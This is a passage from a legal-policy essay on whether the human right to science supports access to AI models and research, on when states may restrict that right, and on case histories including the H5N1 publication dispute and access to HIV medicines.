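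The fullest later treatment of the right is by Alexandra Xanthaki, then the UN's special rapporteur on cultural rights, an independent expert who reports to the Human Rights Council. Xanthaki (2024), *Right to participate in science*, centres on participation and treats access as a condition of it, because nobody can take part in science without data, technology and knowledge. Her model is the community advisory board in HIV and tuberculosis research, where people living with the disease can propose studies, object when researchers leave a group out, and question whether a procedure is useful. An equivalent for AI would go beyond access to a product by giving patients a say in which medical tools a developer builds and tests.

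Xanthaki also counts reverse engineering (taking a product apart to learn how it works) as a way the public does science. She says that benefits should reach everyone "without restrictions based on commercial interests", a stronger position than the Committee's "due incentives". But she does not support unlimited openness, and insists that people do not all have equal expertise, that states must prevent harm as well as spread benefits, and that there is a right *not* to participate. Under that right, a patient could refuse to give data to an AI developer, or refuse an AI diagnosis, without losing treatment.

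Since then UN bodies have written much about AI, though mostly about protecting people from it. Xanthaki's *Artificial intelligence and creativity* (2025) discusses how AI restricts creativity and which safeguards people neglect in their enthusiasm for it. In June 2026 the UN human rights office issued a report on states' duties across the life of an AI system. The University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights* (2026) summarises the report's ten recommendations, none of which is about giving more people access to AI. They include impact assessments, independent oversight and keeping AI out of high-risk settings, such as border management, when states cannot reduce the risk.

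The Committee has been slow to address AI. Surasky (2025), in *The Unforgivable Silence of the Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights*, criticises its 2025 general comment on the environment for omitting AI and other digital technologies. At its February 2026 session, the Committee held what its chair called "an initial reflection" on AI and Covenant rights. The UN Human Rights Office had also invited submissions for a UN study on AI, cultural rights and the right to development. According to the Rutgers AI Ethics Lab's *Expert Panelist for UN Study on AI* (2026), that study was still a draft when experts discussed it in New York in April 2026. So anyone who claims access to a model under Article 15 has to argue from general principles, because there is no UN ruling or detailed guidance to cite.

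### Which kinds of access does the right support?

Article 15 gives the strongest support to claims of access to published knowledge. The Committee counts scientific information as itself a benefit of science, asks states to make the findings and data they fund accessible to the public, and says that scientists have in principle a right to publish. A researcher who wants to publish a new training method and a student who wants to read about it can both rely on Article 15. The claim to access is weaker when a private laboratory has never published the method. The Committee regards secrecy as contrary in principle to the integrity of science, but its firmest statements on openness concern publicly funded research.

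The case for AI outputs delivered through public services is nearly as strong. Weather warnings, translated school materials and X-ray readings are ordinary applications of science, and where they are critical to health or education, access to them is a core obligation. The state runs the service, so it is clearly the party responsible. But the claimant cannot insist on AI, because the state may meet its duty in other ways, for example by hiring more radiologists.

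The strength of a claim to hosted access depends on who is making it and why. A university chemist who needs a model to do competitive research can invoke the right to participate in science and point out that rich universities already have access. A person who would like a better chatbot has a much weaker claim. The ban on discrimination probably helps claimants most, because it applies immediately and does not depend on a state's budget. The government of a country that has ratified the Covenant should make sure that developers there do not vet applicants using discriminatory criteria.

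Nationality is the difficult case. The general comment lists "national origin" among the forbidden grounds of discrimination, and the International Court's 2021 decision suggests that those words may not cover a person's present citizenship. But the Committee has said elsewhere that nationality should not bar access to Covenant rights. A state that reserved a powerful model for its own citizens would therefore have an arguable defence, but it would still have to give reasons for the restriction.

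The Committee asks for "a strong research infrastructure with adequate resources" and asks richer states to contribute funding. It does not mention computing power, but such infrastructure today must include some chips. This supports a claim that governments should be building up computing capacity. The Committee gives no figure, however, and does not entitle any particular laboratory to a particular number of processors.

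The right to science provides little support for a demand for the weights of a particular company's model. Meeting that demand would usually mean the state compelling a private firm to hand over a product when it could provide the same benefit through a service or a different model. The Committee's call for "open source publication of research" concerns research, and states are expected only to promote such publication. Weights are arguably knowledge too, since UNESCO defines technology as knowledge that relates directly to producing or improving goods and services, but much more argument would be needed to justify compulsory release.

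The claim is stronger if public money paid for the training, because the weights then look more like state-funded research data. It is also stronger for scientists who need to examine a model's internal workings, which hosted access often doesn't allow, although letting them study the weights in a secure room might meet that need. Once a developer has chosen to publish the weights, a researcher who downloads and studies them is exercising a freedom that Article 15 protects. In a country bound by the Covenant, the government would then have to give its reasons for forbidding the download.

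## When may a state limit the right to science?

Under Article 4 of the ICESCR, a state may limit the Covenant's rights only by law, only in ways compatible with the nature of those rights, and "solely for the purpose of promoting the general welfare in a democratic society". A government that forbids a download or stops a virologist from publishing a paper therefore has to do more than name a danger. Article 4 does not list national security as a ground for restrictions, unlike several articles of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (ICCPR), so a government with a security concern has to explain how the restriction protects people's welfare. This is easy to explain when the restriction covers a pandemic virus and harder when it covers a trade secret.

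### The limitation test

The UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights spelled out these conditions in its 2020 general comment. A court applying them would ask, in roughly this order:

1. Does the measure limit the right at all?
2. Does a law provide for it, clearly enough that people can foresee how it will apply to them?
3. Does it promote the general welfare in a democratic society?
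4. Is it compatible with the nature of the right, and does it respect the state's core obligations?
5. Is it reasonably capable of achieving its aim?
6. Is it the least restrictive of the measures that could achieve that aim?
7. Do its benefits at least match the burdens it places on people's enjoyment of the right?

The government has to justify any limit. The Committee accepts limits fairly readily when they keep products safe or protect human research subjects, but it requires "a strict burden of justification" for limits on the content of research. It also says that any restriction on scientists' right to publish must be compatible with Article 4.

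International drug control conventions class certain substances as harmful and medically worthless, and some states forbid research on them. The Committee says some of these classifications never had enough scientific support, and gives the example of cannabis, which can treat certain epilepsies. It treats a ban on such research as a limitation that has to pass the test, and asks states to review their policies regularly. So a restriction has to pass the test even if a treaty labels something dangerous, and a restriction that was justified when a government adopted it may later become unjustified.

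The condition about core obligations limits states less than it seems to. Several of those obligations forbid only unjustified restrictions, so a court still has to use the rest of the test to decide whether a restriction is justified. Other core obligations are firmer, and on the Committee's reading a state could hardly cite a general danger to cut patients off from an application that is critical to their health.

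The Committee endorses the precautionary principle, under which a government acts against unacceptable harm before the science is certain. Harm can be unacceptable because it threatens human life or health, is serious and effectively irreversible, is unfair to present or future generations, or is imposed without proper consideration of the rights of the people affected. The Committee admits that the principle is controversial for research itself, and applies it more broadly to the use of results. A regulator can therefore hold back a risky product on less evidence than it would need to stop the research behind it. Publication is harder to classify, because a paper is part of the research and also lets other people use the results.

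In disputed cases, the Committee wants the public to hear about the risks and help decide whether they are acceptable. This is good advice for a dam or a pesticide, but it is harder to follow when a detailed explanation of the risk would also show people how to cause the harm.

Some argue that the right never protected harmful science, so the test does not apply. *A Duty to Protect from Science*, an article on research security and international law, reads the Committee's definition of progress this way because the definition stresses science's capacity to contribute to human well-being. This reading is hard to reconcile with the drafters' refusal to tie science to approved ends. The article itself reports that the drafters also left out, apparently on purpose, a duty to protect citizens from discoveries used "to create fear and unrest among the people". The Committee's treatment of drug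 research also counts against this reading.

In any case, the argument is of little use for dual-use work, because the same paper can help both a vaccine maker and an attacker. Under Article 5, the Covenant gives nobody a right to act with the aim of destroying other people's rights, so someone who wants a virus in order to kill has no claim under it. A virologist who hopes to prevent a pandemic does have a claim, and the government must justify any limit on it under Article 4.

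### A duty to anticipate harm

The legal scholar Samantha Besson argues that the right to science requires states to anticipate harm as well as provide access. On this view, a government can breach the right by promoting a technology without looking for the damage it may do.

Donders and Plozza, in *Look before you leap*, show how existing law could support such a duty. They concede that anticipation is not yet a legal concept, and base it on states' obligation to prevent harm, the precautionary principle and due diligence. Roughly, due diligence means checking the available information for known risks, and precaution means inferring unknown risks from incomplete information. In a passage quoted in *A Duty to Protect from Science*, they say that the response should be proportionate to the harm's size, reversibility and likelihood, and should not disproportionately damage scientific freedom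 or the benefits of science.

If the duty is separate from the right to science and competes with it, every restriction is an exception that the government has to defend. If the duty is part of the right, the government can present a restriction as a way of fulfilling the right, and people exposed to a technology can complain that the state did too little. The second position suits people who bear a technology's risks without using it, but a ministry could try to justify any ban simply by calling it an act of anticipation. The conditions that Donders and Plozza attach prevent this, because they largely repeat what Article 4 already requires.

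Vagueness is another problem. *A Duty to Protect from Science* accepts that it may be unclear what triggers a duty to act before any harm has happened. A duty to investigate seems easier to defend against this objection than a duty to prohibit, because a state can always be expected to investigate, but what it should do next depends on what it finds.

### Research security

Governments call measures that protect research from theft and foreign interference "research security". *A Duty to Protect from Science* opens with the case of Robert Mo, a Chinese national who took hybrid corn seeds from American companies' fields in Iowa and hid them in his luggage. In 2016 a US court sentenced him to three years in prison. In 2023 the intelligence chiefs of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand accused China of the most sustained theft of intellectual property in history.

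The article argues that research-security programmes can be lawful under the right to science, but only if they comply with it. They must have a basis in law, and states must not apply them arbitrarily or discriminate. The article's example of a programme that failed this test is the "China Initiative", which it accuses of subjecting Chinese academics to needless surveillance and malicious prosecution by the US Justice Department because of their ethnicity or heritage. The United States has not ratified the Covenant, so those academics could not have relied on Article 15, but the example still shows the kind of restriction the right does not allow. Mo went to prison for something he did, whereas a rule that treats researchers as suspects because of where their parents were born restricts people who have done nothing wrong, and probably misses thieves of other backgrounds.

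The article is less convincing when it defends economic protectionism. It points out that trade law has long let states favour domestic producers, and concludes that they may also keep valuable research from foreigners. But a measure that trade law permits can still breach the Covenant, under which states may limit the right only to promote the general welfare and should encourage scientific contacts abroad. A government might argue that protecting an industry serves the general welfare, but it would still have to show that withholding the science was the least restrictive way to do so.

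### The duty to protect life

People endangered by a technology can also rely on the right to life in Article 6 of the ICCPR. In *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, a paper mostly about legal rights for AI systems, Alexander and Simon (2026) argue that people would keep a right to protection from AI harms whatever rights the systems acquired. They add that a state may in some cases violate international law if it fails to protect civilians from being killed by private actors.

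One of their authorities is *Osman v. United Kingdom* (European Court of Human Rights, 1998). A London teacher who had become obsessed with a pupil shot the boy and killed his father. The Court said that police must take reasonable steps when they know, or ought to know, of a real and immediate risk to the life of an identified person, but found that the police had not breached this duty. The standard fits an engineered pandemic much less well, because nobody can identify the victims or the date in advance.

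The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the ICCPR, says in General Comment 36 (2018) that the duty to protect life extends to reasonably foreseeable threats from private people and organisations. The Committee also tells states to stop the proliferation of weapons of mass destruction, including to non-state groups. A state that restricts access to a pathogen can therefore argue that another treaty requires it to act.

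Druzin, Boute and Ramsden argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) that the right to life already obliges states to regulate AI development to reduce the risk of human extinction, and that scientific uncertainty does not excuse them. They argue that the precautionary principle is a general principle of international law, so it shapes what the right to life requires everywhere. Experts disagree about how likely AI is to cause human extinction, but most accept that the risk is above zero, and the harm would be total and irreversible.

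The weakest part of the argument is the legal status of precaution, whose exact scope remains in dispute. If precaution binds states only where a treaty adopts it, the obligation to regulate narrows to reasonably foreseeable threats. That may still be enough, because a danger that many AI researchers warn about is hard to call unforeseeable. But an obligation to regulate does little to settle which rules a state should adopt. A state could meet it by inspecting laboratories, restricting certain models or making developers liable, and these measures burden users to very different degrees. The right to life can give a restriction its legitimate aim and can rule out doing nothing, but Article 4 still governs the choice among protective measures.

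The two treaties also bind different countries. Of the two leading AI powers, the United States has ratified only the ICCPR, in 1992, so it has a treaty duty to protect life but none to share science. China has ratified the ICESCR but only signed the ICCPR, so it has a treaty duty to share science but none to protect life.

### What courts have decided

Nobody has yet tested these arguments in a case about weapons. The best-known decisions on limits to scientific progress concern reproduction, and each of them rested on a right other than the right to science.

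In *Artavia Murillo v. Costa Rica* (2012), nine couples challenged a ban on in vitro fertilisation (IVF). A 1995 decree had allowed IVF for married couples, but the constitutional chamber of Costa Rica's supreme court struck it down in 2000 because IVF leads to the loss of embryos. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights ruled for the couples. It reasoned that, under the American Convention on Human Rights, conception begins when an embryo implants in the womb, and that the protection of prenatal life increases gradually. Embryos are also lost in natural pregnancies, so the ban did little to protect them, while it severely harmed infertile people, especially those who could not afford treatment abroad.

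The Court found violations of Articles 5(1), 7, 11(2) and 17(2) of the American Convention, which protect personal integrity, personal liberty, private life and the right to found a family. It used the right to science to interpret these articles, holding that private life and reproductive autonomy extend to benefiting from scientific progress. The Court could not apply the right to science directly because the regional protocol that contains it allows petitions only about education and trade unions.

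In *Parrillo v. Italy* (2015), the European Court of Human Rights accepted a 2004 Italian law that prohibited donating embryos to research. Adelina Parrillo and her partner had frozen five embryos before he died in 2003. She no longer wanted a pregnancy and asked to donate them to research. The European Convention on Human Rights has no right to science, so she relied on her rights to private life (Article 8) and property (Article 1 of the first protocol). The Court rejected the property claim, holding that embryos are not possessions. By sixteen votes to one, it found no violation of Article 8. It gave Italy wide discretion because European countries disagreed deeply about embryo research and because it did not regard donating embryos as part of the core of private life. Parrillo objected that Italian laboratories were using cell lines from embryos destroyed abroad, but the Court answered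 that this did not directly affect her.

A court applying the Covenant's test should find that objection more troubling. If a state forbids research but lets its scientists use the products of that research, one may reasonably ask how much the ban achieves.

*S.C. and G.P. v. Italy* (2019), which concerned the same Italian law, came closest to a ruling on Article 15 because it went before the UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights itself. An Italian clinic had insisted on transferring an embryo to S.C. after she changed her mind, telling her that she could withdraw consent only before fertilisation. She later miscarried. The couple also wanted to donate embryos affected by a hereditary disease to research. The Committee found violations of the right to health (Article 12) and, for S.C., also of Article 12 together with the equal rights of women and men (Article 3). It declared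 the Article 15 claim inadmissible because the couple had not substantiated how the research ban violated their own rights.

The court or committee found no violation of the right to science in any of the three cases, and none involved a technology that one person could use to attack another. The refused applicant can cite *Artavia Murillo* to show that judges will examine whether a ban really protects what the state says it protects. Governments can cite *Parrillo* to show that judges may defer to parliaments on morally contested science. *S.C. and G.P.* adds a practical obstacle to complaints about blocked research, because the benefits of research usually go to people other than the complainant.

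### The H5N1 influenza papers

The fullest example of a security dispute over science is the one over bird flu research. H5N1 influenza had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it. Almost all of them had caught it from birds, and it did not spread from person to person. In September 2011 Ron Fouchier, a virologist at the Erasmus Medical Centre in Rotterdam, told a conference in Malta that his team had produced a version of the virus that spread through the air between ferrets, whose respiratory systems resemble ours. As few as five mutations might be enough to make the virus spread this way. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who ran laboratories in Wisconsin and Tokyo, had done similar work. The US National Institutes of Health funded both teams, which sent their papers to *Science* and *Nature*.

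US officials asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel that advises the government on research open to misuse, to review the manuscripts. Epstein (2025), in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, stresses that the board had no legal authority over publication. In December 2011, the board recommended that the journals publish the papers without methodological details that an attacker could use. Under the plan, as described in *A bio-objects approach to biosecurity*, authorised researchers would still receive the full text.

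Nobody could make that plan work. One laboratory was in the Netherlands and one of the journals was international, and according to *Grand Challenges for Biosafety and Biosecurity*, no authority was able and willing to decide who should get the details. The editors of both journals were reluctant to withhold the details from flu researchers who needed them. Meanwhile, 39 influenza scientists, including the lead authors, agreed in January 2012 to pause such experiments for 60 days, but the pause lasted about a year.

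In February, participants at a World Health Organization meeting recommended full publication. In March, the US board reviewed revised manuscripts and reversed itself, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by twelve votes to six for Fouchier's. The majority now thought that knowing the specific mutations might improve surveillance of the virus in the wild. The dissenters replied that the surveillance network was too poor to catch a dangerous strain in time, and that Fouchier's paper could enable misuse in the near term.

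*Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, but Fouchier also needed an export licence. The Dutch government had decided that sending his manuscript to *Science*, an American journal, was an export of dual-use technology under a 2009 EU regulation, which lists highly pathogenic bird flu. Enemark (2017), in *Influenza Virus Research and Eu Export Regulations*, calls this the first time a government in Europe had required a scientist to get a licence before submitting a paper. The maximum penalty for exporting without one was six years in prison or a fine of €78,000. Fouchier applied under protest, and Henk Bleker, the state secretary responsible, granted the licence on 27 April. In a short letter to parliament, *Vogelpestcrisis (Aviaire influenza)* (2012), Bleker cited only the American board's favourable advice and the US government's decision to follow it.

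### The Dutch courts

The medical centre went to court anyway, because it wanted to establish that research papers do not need export licences. It relied on two exceptions in the regulation, for information "in the public domain" and for "basic scientific research". It argued that the methods were already well known and that the team had only wanted to understand how a flu virus becomes transmissible between mammals.

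On 20 September 2013 the district court in Haarlem rejected both arguments. It read the exceptions narrowly because the regulation exists to prevent the spread of weapons. Fouchier had identified and described the particular genetic changes needed, which went beyond the known methods. *Science*'s interest in the paper also suggested that the results were new. The regulation defines basic research as work "not primarily directed towards a specific practical aim", and the court considered making H5N1 airborne a practical aim. It added that scientists cannot decide for themselves whether their work is basic, since that would undermine states' duty, under UN Security Council Resolution 1540, to keep biological weapons from spreading.

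The point about who decides is sound, because an exemption that researchers could grant themselves would not control much. The reasoning on practical aims is more doubtful, because almost any experiment tries to make something happen, and much basic biology works by producing a result in order to study it. But Fouchier had not helped his own case. Koos van der Bruggen, a Dutch specialist in research ethics, noted in an interview in Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015) that Fouchier called the work fundamental in this dispute but elsewhere presented it as a way to prevent bird flu or find vaccines.

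In mid-2015 the court of appeal in Amsterdam annulled the ruling without deciding whether the research was basic. Fouchier had applied for a licence and received it, so there was no damage to remedy, and the district court should not have taken the case. A scientist who wants a ruling on the principle would apparently have to refuse to apply for a licence, or be refused one, and then sue. The government maintained, in an answer recorded in the 2015–16 session of the Tweede Kamer, the Dutch lower house, that researchers must check before publishing whether they need a licence.

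### Applying the test to H5N1

The Netherlands is a party to the Covenant, and the record is detailed enough to work out whether the Dutch measures would have met the Article 4 test. No judge applied that test. The lawsuit was about the wording of an EU regulation, and the Committee published its general comment only in 2020.

The American board's request is a borderline case of a limit on the right, since the journals could have ignored it. If a Covenant state made such a request, a court might find that advice restricts nobody, or that it amounts to pressure when it comes from a panel serving the government that pays for the research. The second finding would be enough to make the request impermissible, because no law provided for it. The Dutch licence rule is more clearly a limit. Breaking it could lead to prison, and van der Bruggen recalled that Fouchier stopped discussing the disputed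 details. The appeal court saw no damage once Fouchier had a licence, but a licence rule can restrict publication even if the government eventually grants the licence.

A limit on the right to science must have a basis in law. The regulation was public and named the virus, but a virologist might not have foreseen its use on a manuscript. No European government had used it that way, and ministers later conceded, in a letter in the records of the Tweede Kamer, that Fouchier had learned of the requirement at a very late stage. According to a presentation published by UNODA (2021), the UN's disarmament office, officials saw an export licence as the only instrument available. They seem to have identified a danger and then looked for a law to address it. The rule probably meets the requirement, because it plainly covers technology related to listed viruses, but the government should be embarrassed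 by how it was applied.

*The aim.* Preventing a pandemic or a biological attack obviously serves the general welfare, and the state's duty to protect life strengthens the point.

*The nature of the right.* UNESCO's definition of science includes sharing findings so that others can check them. A permanent ban on the whole paper would have prevented that, whereas a delay or limits on a few details would have preserved most of it. The rule's potential breadth is also a concern. Fouchier told CIDRAP (*Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings*, 2013) that hundreds of papers a year on listed pathogens would need permits across the EU.

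Refusing the licence would have been hard to defend as *capable of achieving its aim*, because Fouchier had already announced the main result in Malta and Kawaoka's similar paper was going ahead in *Nature*. The rule also depended on where the manuscript was sent. Van der Bruggen pointed out that a paper in a Dutch journal would formally have needed no licence, though readers abroad could have had it within minutes.

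Fouchier argued that the methods were already available, so publishing them added no danger. Enemark answers that a paper gathers scattered information and explains it clearly, which can greatly reduce the time and skill an attacker needs. Enemark also cites research by Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley suggesting that weapons programmes depend heavily on organisation and management, which nobody can learn from a journal. Withholding the details might have slowed an unskilled attacker somewhat, but the evidence that it would have stopped a capable one is poor.

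*The least restrictive means.* Under the regulation, the government could only refuse the export or allow the full paper. Enemark proposes a third option, a permit for "targeted export" under which the government approves a list of named recipients, much as an AI company does with vetted access. Flu researchers with a genuine need would get the full paper, but the general public would not. The government would also send the findings to every member state of the Biological Weapons Convention, to show that it was not hiding a weapons programme. That may reassure diplomats, but it would also give the findings to any member state that had a secret weapons programme of its own.

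The lack of a less restrictive system would have given the Dutch government only a limited defence, because a state that could have set one up and did not should get little credit for its absence. Scientists had built a live polio virus from purchased genetic material in 2002, and in 2005 two journals published work on the 1918 influenza virus after the US board had considered the risks, so governments had years of warning that a harder case would come. In 2014 the Dutch government also turned down a proposal for a permanent commission to advise scientists on such risks, saying that its own export and biosecurity offices had the expertise. Van der Bruggen objected that neither office is independent of government.

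*Benefits and burdens.* The estimates of both benefits and burdens were unreliable. Enemark reports that Marc Lipsitch and Alison Galvani estimated a nearly 20% chance that a scientist somewhere would be accidentally infected over ten years, which suggests that repeating the experiment in less careful laboratories was at least as worrying as terrorism. The death rate among people, about 53%, was probably too high because it counted only confirmed cases. None of the ferrets that caught the virus through the air died. If the new virus was milder than people feared, publishing the paper was less dangerous, but its warning was also less valuable.

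Enemark thinks the precautionary principle is too strict here because a pandemic eventually ends and is therefore not irreversible. This fits badly with the Committee's definition, under which a threat to human life is enough, and the deaths a pandemic causes are irreversible. The better argument for publication is that withholding the paper could also lead to deaths, if it slowed work on surveillance or vaccines. When both choices put lives at risk, the precautionary principle does not automatically favour either publishing or withholding.

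A court applying Article 4 would probably have upheld a short delay in December 2011, while experts assessed the papers and governments tried to arrange restricted distribution. By late April 2012 a refusal would have been very hard to defend, because the US board had changed its advice, the WHO meeting had favoured publication, and efforts to arrange restricted distribution had failed. The licence requirement is the hardest to judge. It let the state check a real danger, but the government imposed it late, under a rule that depended on where the journal was, and Bleker said little in his letter about the Dutch government's own reasons.

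## How did campaigners win access to patented medicines?

The companies that stopped others from copying their HIV drugs in the 1990s were protecting their income, whereas Dutch officials held up Ron Fouchier's paper because of what a reader might do with it. Nobody could use the HIV drugs to attack someone, so companies and campaigners argued almost entirely about price and supply.

### How a patent keeps a price high

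A patent lets its holder stop others from making, selling or importing an invention for a fixed number of years. As the World Trade Organization (WTO) points out in *TRIPS and pharmaceutical patents* (2006), it does not give the holder permission to sell the invention, which for medicines is a regulator's decision. When several firms make the same pill, competition pushes the price towards the cost of manufacture. A single seller can charge whatever price earns the most, which in an unequal country may mean selling to very few people.

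Suppose 1,000 people need a drug that costs $200 a year to make. Fifty of them can pay $10,000 and the rest can pay $350. If the company has to choose one price, it makes a profit of $490,000 by charging $10,000 and selling to fifty people, but only $150,000 by charging $350 and selling to all of them. It could charge rich and poor buyers different prices, but then cheap pills might be resold in expensive markets, and rich buyers might ask why they pay more.

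Until the 1990s, each country decided for itself whether medicines could be patented. WHO's *Globalization, TRIPS and access to pharmaceuticals* reports that more than 40 countries gave medicines no patent protection. Others, including India from 1972, granted patents only on the process for making a drug, so anyone who found another way to make it could sell it.

The Agreement on Trade-Related Aspects of Intellectual Property Rights (TRIPS), which governments signed in 1994 along with the treaty creating the WTO, removed that choice. *Product patents and access to innovative medicines in a post-TRIPS era* (2019) explains that every WTO member except the least-developed countries must grant 20-year patents on medicines themselves. Rich countries had to comply by 1996 and most developing countries by 2000. India and others that did not yet patent medicines themselves had until 2005. The least-developed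 countries initially had until 2006, but WTO members extended the deadline for medicines to 2016 and later to 2033. A country that breaks the rules risks trade sanctions. Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), a medical charity that campaigned against high drug prices, calls TRIPS a one-size-fits-all policy and says the drug industry had pushed for such a policy for decades.

TRIPS leaves governments some ways to get patented products more cheaply or without the patent holder's consent. They may allow parallel imports, buying the company's own product in a country where it sells for less. They may also issue a compulsory licence, which permits someone to make a patented product without the holder's consent. A government must normally try to negotiate first, though it can skip this step in an emergency or for public non-commercial use. It must also pay the patent holder adequately. The goods must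 be mainly for its own market, which was a serious problem for countries with no drug factories.

### From $10,000 a year to $35

From 1996, doctors could keep people with HIV alive by giving them three drugs together. In 2000 a year's treatment cost more than $10,000 in the United States, and about 25 million people in sub-Saharan Africa had the virus.

Brazil was the first developing country to treat people with HIV on a large scale. It guaranteed free treatment by law in 1996, and its laboratories made their own versions of drugs that were not patented in Brazil. An MSF briefing published by Scoop, a New Zealand news site, reports that Brazil was treating more than 90,000 people by early 2001 and had saved over $472 million on hospital care and related illnesses between 1997 and 1999.

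In May 2000 five drug companies began offering discounts on AIDS drugs, country by country, through a programme with UN agencies. Senegal paid between $1,008 and $1,821 per patient a year, and the companies refused to disclose what they charged Uganda and Rwanda. In February 2001 the Indian manufacturer Cipla offered a three-drug combination for $350 per patient a year to MSF and $600 to governments. MSF welcomed the offer in *AIDS triple therapy for less than $1 per day* (2001) and asked Cipla to give governments the lower price too.

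The table shows the price of a standard first treatment over time. The early figures are from MSF's *Accessing ARVs* and *Untangling the Web of Price Reductions* (2003). The later figures are from HIV i-Base's *First-line ART drops below US $45 a year for low-income countries*, the Global Fund (2023), which pays for treatment in poorer countries, and the American advocacy group Friends of the Global Fight (2026).

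| Year | Offer | Price per person per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | Brand-name drugs | $10,439 |
| 2000 | Brazil's programme | $2,767 |
| 2001 | Cipla, to MSF | $350 |
| 2003 | Cheapest brand-name combination | $727 |
| 2003 | Cheapest generic combination | $201 |
| 2017 | Newer generic pill (TLD) | about $75 |
| 2023 | TLD, through the Global Fund | under $45 |
| 2026 | Treatment price in Global Fund programmes | $35 |

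The drugs also improved. Cipla's combination included stavudine, which can cause lasting nerve damage, while TLD is one daily pill with much milder side effects.

MSF's *Untangling the Web* (2013) credits the fall in prices mainly to generic competition. Readers might discount this verdict a little because MSF campaigned for generics, but the timing supports it. Brand-name companies cut their prices to well below $1,000 only after Cipla's offer, and two years later they still charged more than three times the best generic price.

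Many buyers could not get the published prices. MSF's *Untangling the web of price reductions* (2004) found that only 31% of Latin American and Caribbean countries qualified for the brand-name companies' best offers. Roche charged $942 a year for one drug in Malawi and $3,201 in Ukraine. Ranbaxy, an Indian company, sold a three-in-one pill to any country for $292, but only in orders of at least 1.5 million units. Treating a small child whose first drugs had failed cost $3,150, nearly three times as much as treating an adult, because few companies made suitable doses.

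### Two court cases in South Africa

In 1997 South Africa passed a law that allowed parallel imports of medicines and required pharmacists to offer generic substitutes. About 40 drug companies sued, arguing that the law gave the health minister too much power and violated their property rights. The US government put South Africa on a trade watch list, but softened its position after AIDS activists repeatedly disrupted Vice President Al Gore's presidential campaign in 1999.

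The hearing opened in Pretoria in March 2001, a month after Cipla had shown how cheaply it could make the drugs. The court let the Treatment Action Campaign (TAC), a South African patients' movement, join the case and submit evidence about people dying without treatment. On 19 April the companies dropped the case and agreed to pay the government's legal costs. Other countries had no judgment to cite, but the case had shown how much such a lawsuit could damage the companies' reputation.

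South Africa's government still did not start treating people. President Thabo Mbeki doubted that HIV caused AIDS, and TAC soon took the government to court over nevirapine. One dose each for mother and baby could roughly halve the risk of the mother infecting her baby at birth. The manufacturer had offered the drug free for five years, but the government confined it to two research sites in each province, while about 70,000 babies a year caught the virus from their mothers.

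In July 2002, in *Minister of Health v. Treatment Action Campaign*, the Constitutional Court held unanimously that this policy was unreasonable. South Africa's constitution gives everyone a right of access to health care and requires the state to take reasonable measures, within its resources, to fulfil it. The Court ordered the government to:

- lift the restriction without delay;
- let doctors at other public hospitals and clinics prescribe nevirapine where it was medically indicated;
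- train counsellors where necessary;
- take reasonable steps to extend testing and counselling.

The judges declined to define a minimum level of care that everyone could demand, and did not supervise the government's compliance. But their order was much more useful to patients than the companies' retreat had been, because it specified what a named ministry had to do.

In 2003 TAC also used competition law. South Africa's Competition Commission found that GlaxoSmithKline and Boehringer Ingelheim had charged excessive prices and refused licences to generic makers. In December both companies settled by agreeing to license their drugs. The cabinet had approved a national treatment programme the month before. Chigwedere and colleagues, in *Estimating the Lost Benefits of Antiretroviral Drug Use in South Africa* (2008), estimated that the delay in starting such a programme caused more than 330,000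 deaths.

### Were patents the real barrier?

Patents cannot explain every case in which people went without treatment, since the South African government withheld nevirapine even when it was free. Amir Attaran and Lee Gillespie-White made this argument about patents in October 2001 in *Do Patents for Antiretroviral Drugs Constrain Access to AIDS Treatment in Africa?* They checked 15 HIV drugs in 53 African countries and found patents for only 172 of the 795 combinations of drug and country, or about 22%. Hardly anyone received treatment even in the many countries with few or no patents. They concluded that poverty and a lack of foreign aid limited access more than patents did.

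The patent count is useful, but it gives a small country the same weight as South Africa, which had more people with HIV than any other country and patents on 13 of the 15 drugs. Patients also need three drugs at once, so a patent on one of them can block a cheap combination. And a country with no patents and no factories can import generics only if a manufacturer elsewhere is free to make them. In 2001 that manufacturer was usually Indian, and India had to start granting patents on medicines again in 2005.

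More importantly, the shortage of money depended on the price of the drugs. Drugs for a million people would have cost about $10 billion a year at the American price and $350 million at Cipla's. Donors who thought treatment in Africa was hopelessly expensive were partly reacting to prices that patents had raised. Attaran and Gillespie-White were right that removing patents would not be enough, but that doesn't mean patents were unimportant.

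### The Doha Declaration

A few weeks before WTO ministers met in Doha, Qatar, in November 2001, someone mailed anthrax spores to American politicians and journalists. The United States and Canada both considered overriding Bayer's patent on an antibiotic that treats anthrax, which made it awkward for them to argue that African governments should not override patents on AIDS drugs.

The WTO's *Declaration on the TRIPS Agreement and Public Health* (2001) accepts that patents are important for developing new medicines and recognises concerns about their effect on prices. It states that TRIPS "does not and should not prevent" governments from protecting public health. Each country may choose its own grounds for compulsory licences and decide what counts as an emergency.

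MSF's *The Doha Declaration gives primacy to public health* presents the declaration as the answer to the campaigners' question. Correa and Ido (2021) more cautiously write that its main contribution was to reaffirm options that TRIPS already allowed. That was still valuable, because a health minister under pressure from Washington could now cite a text that the United States had signed. But governments have used the options unevenly. A UN special rapporteur on health told the Human Rights Council that more and more developing countries were accepting stricter patent rules than TRIPS requires, and criticised the effect of free trade agreements on access to medicines.

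### Thailand, Brazil and India

Thailand issued a compulsory licence in November 2006 for efavirenz, an HIV drug from Merck, and two months later for Abbott's HIV drug Kaletra and a heart medicine. Abbott retaliated by withdrawing its applications to sell seven new medicines in Thailand, including a version of Kaletra that did not need refrigeration. The United States moved Thailand to a more serious trade watch list. But the Kaletra licence also led Abbott to cut the drug's price from about $2,200 to $1,000 a year in more than 40 poorer countries. *Government use licenses in Thailand* (Yamabhai et al., 2011) estimated that the country's licences on seven drugs would bring treatment to about 84,000 more patients over five years.

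Brazil had won discounts in 2001 just by threatening to issue compulsory licences. In 2007 it issued one, also for efavirenz. Merck was charging $1.59 a pill and offered to cut the price to $1.10, while Indian companies sold the same drug for about 45 cents. Brazil imported Indian pills at once, but its state laboratory did not start supplying the drug until 2009. A licence evidently lowers prices much faster when another manufacturer is already making the drug.

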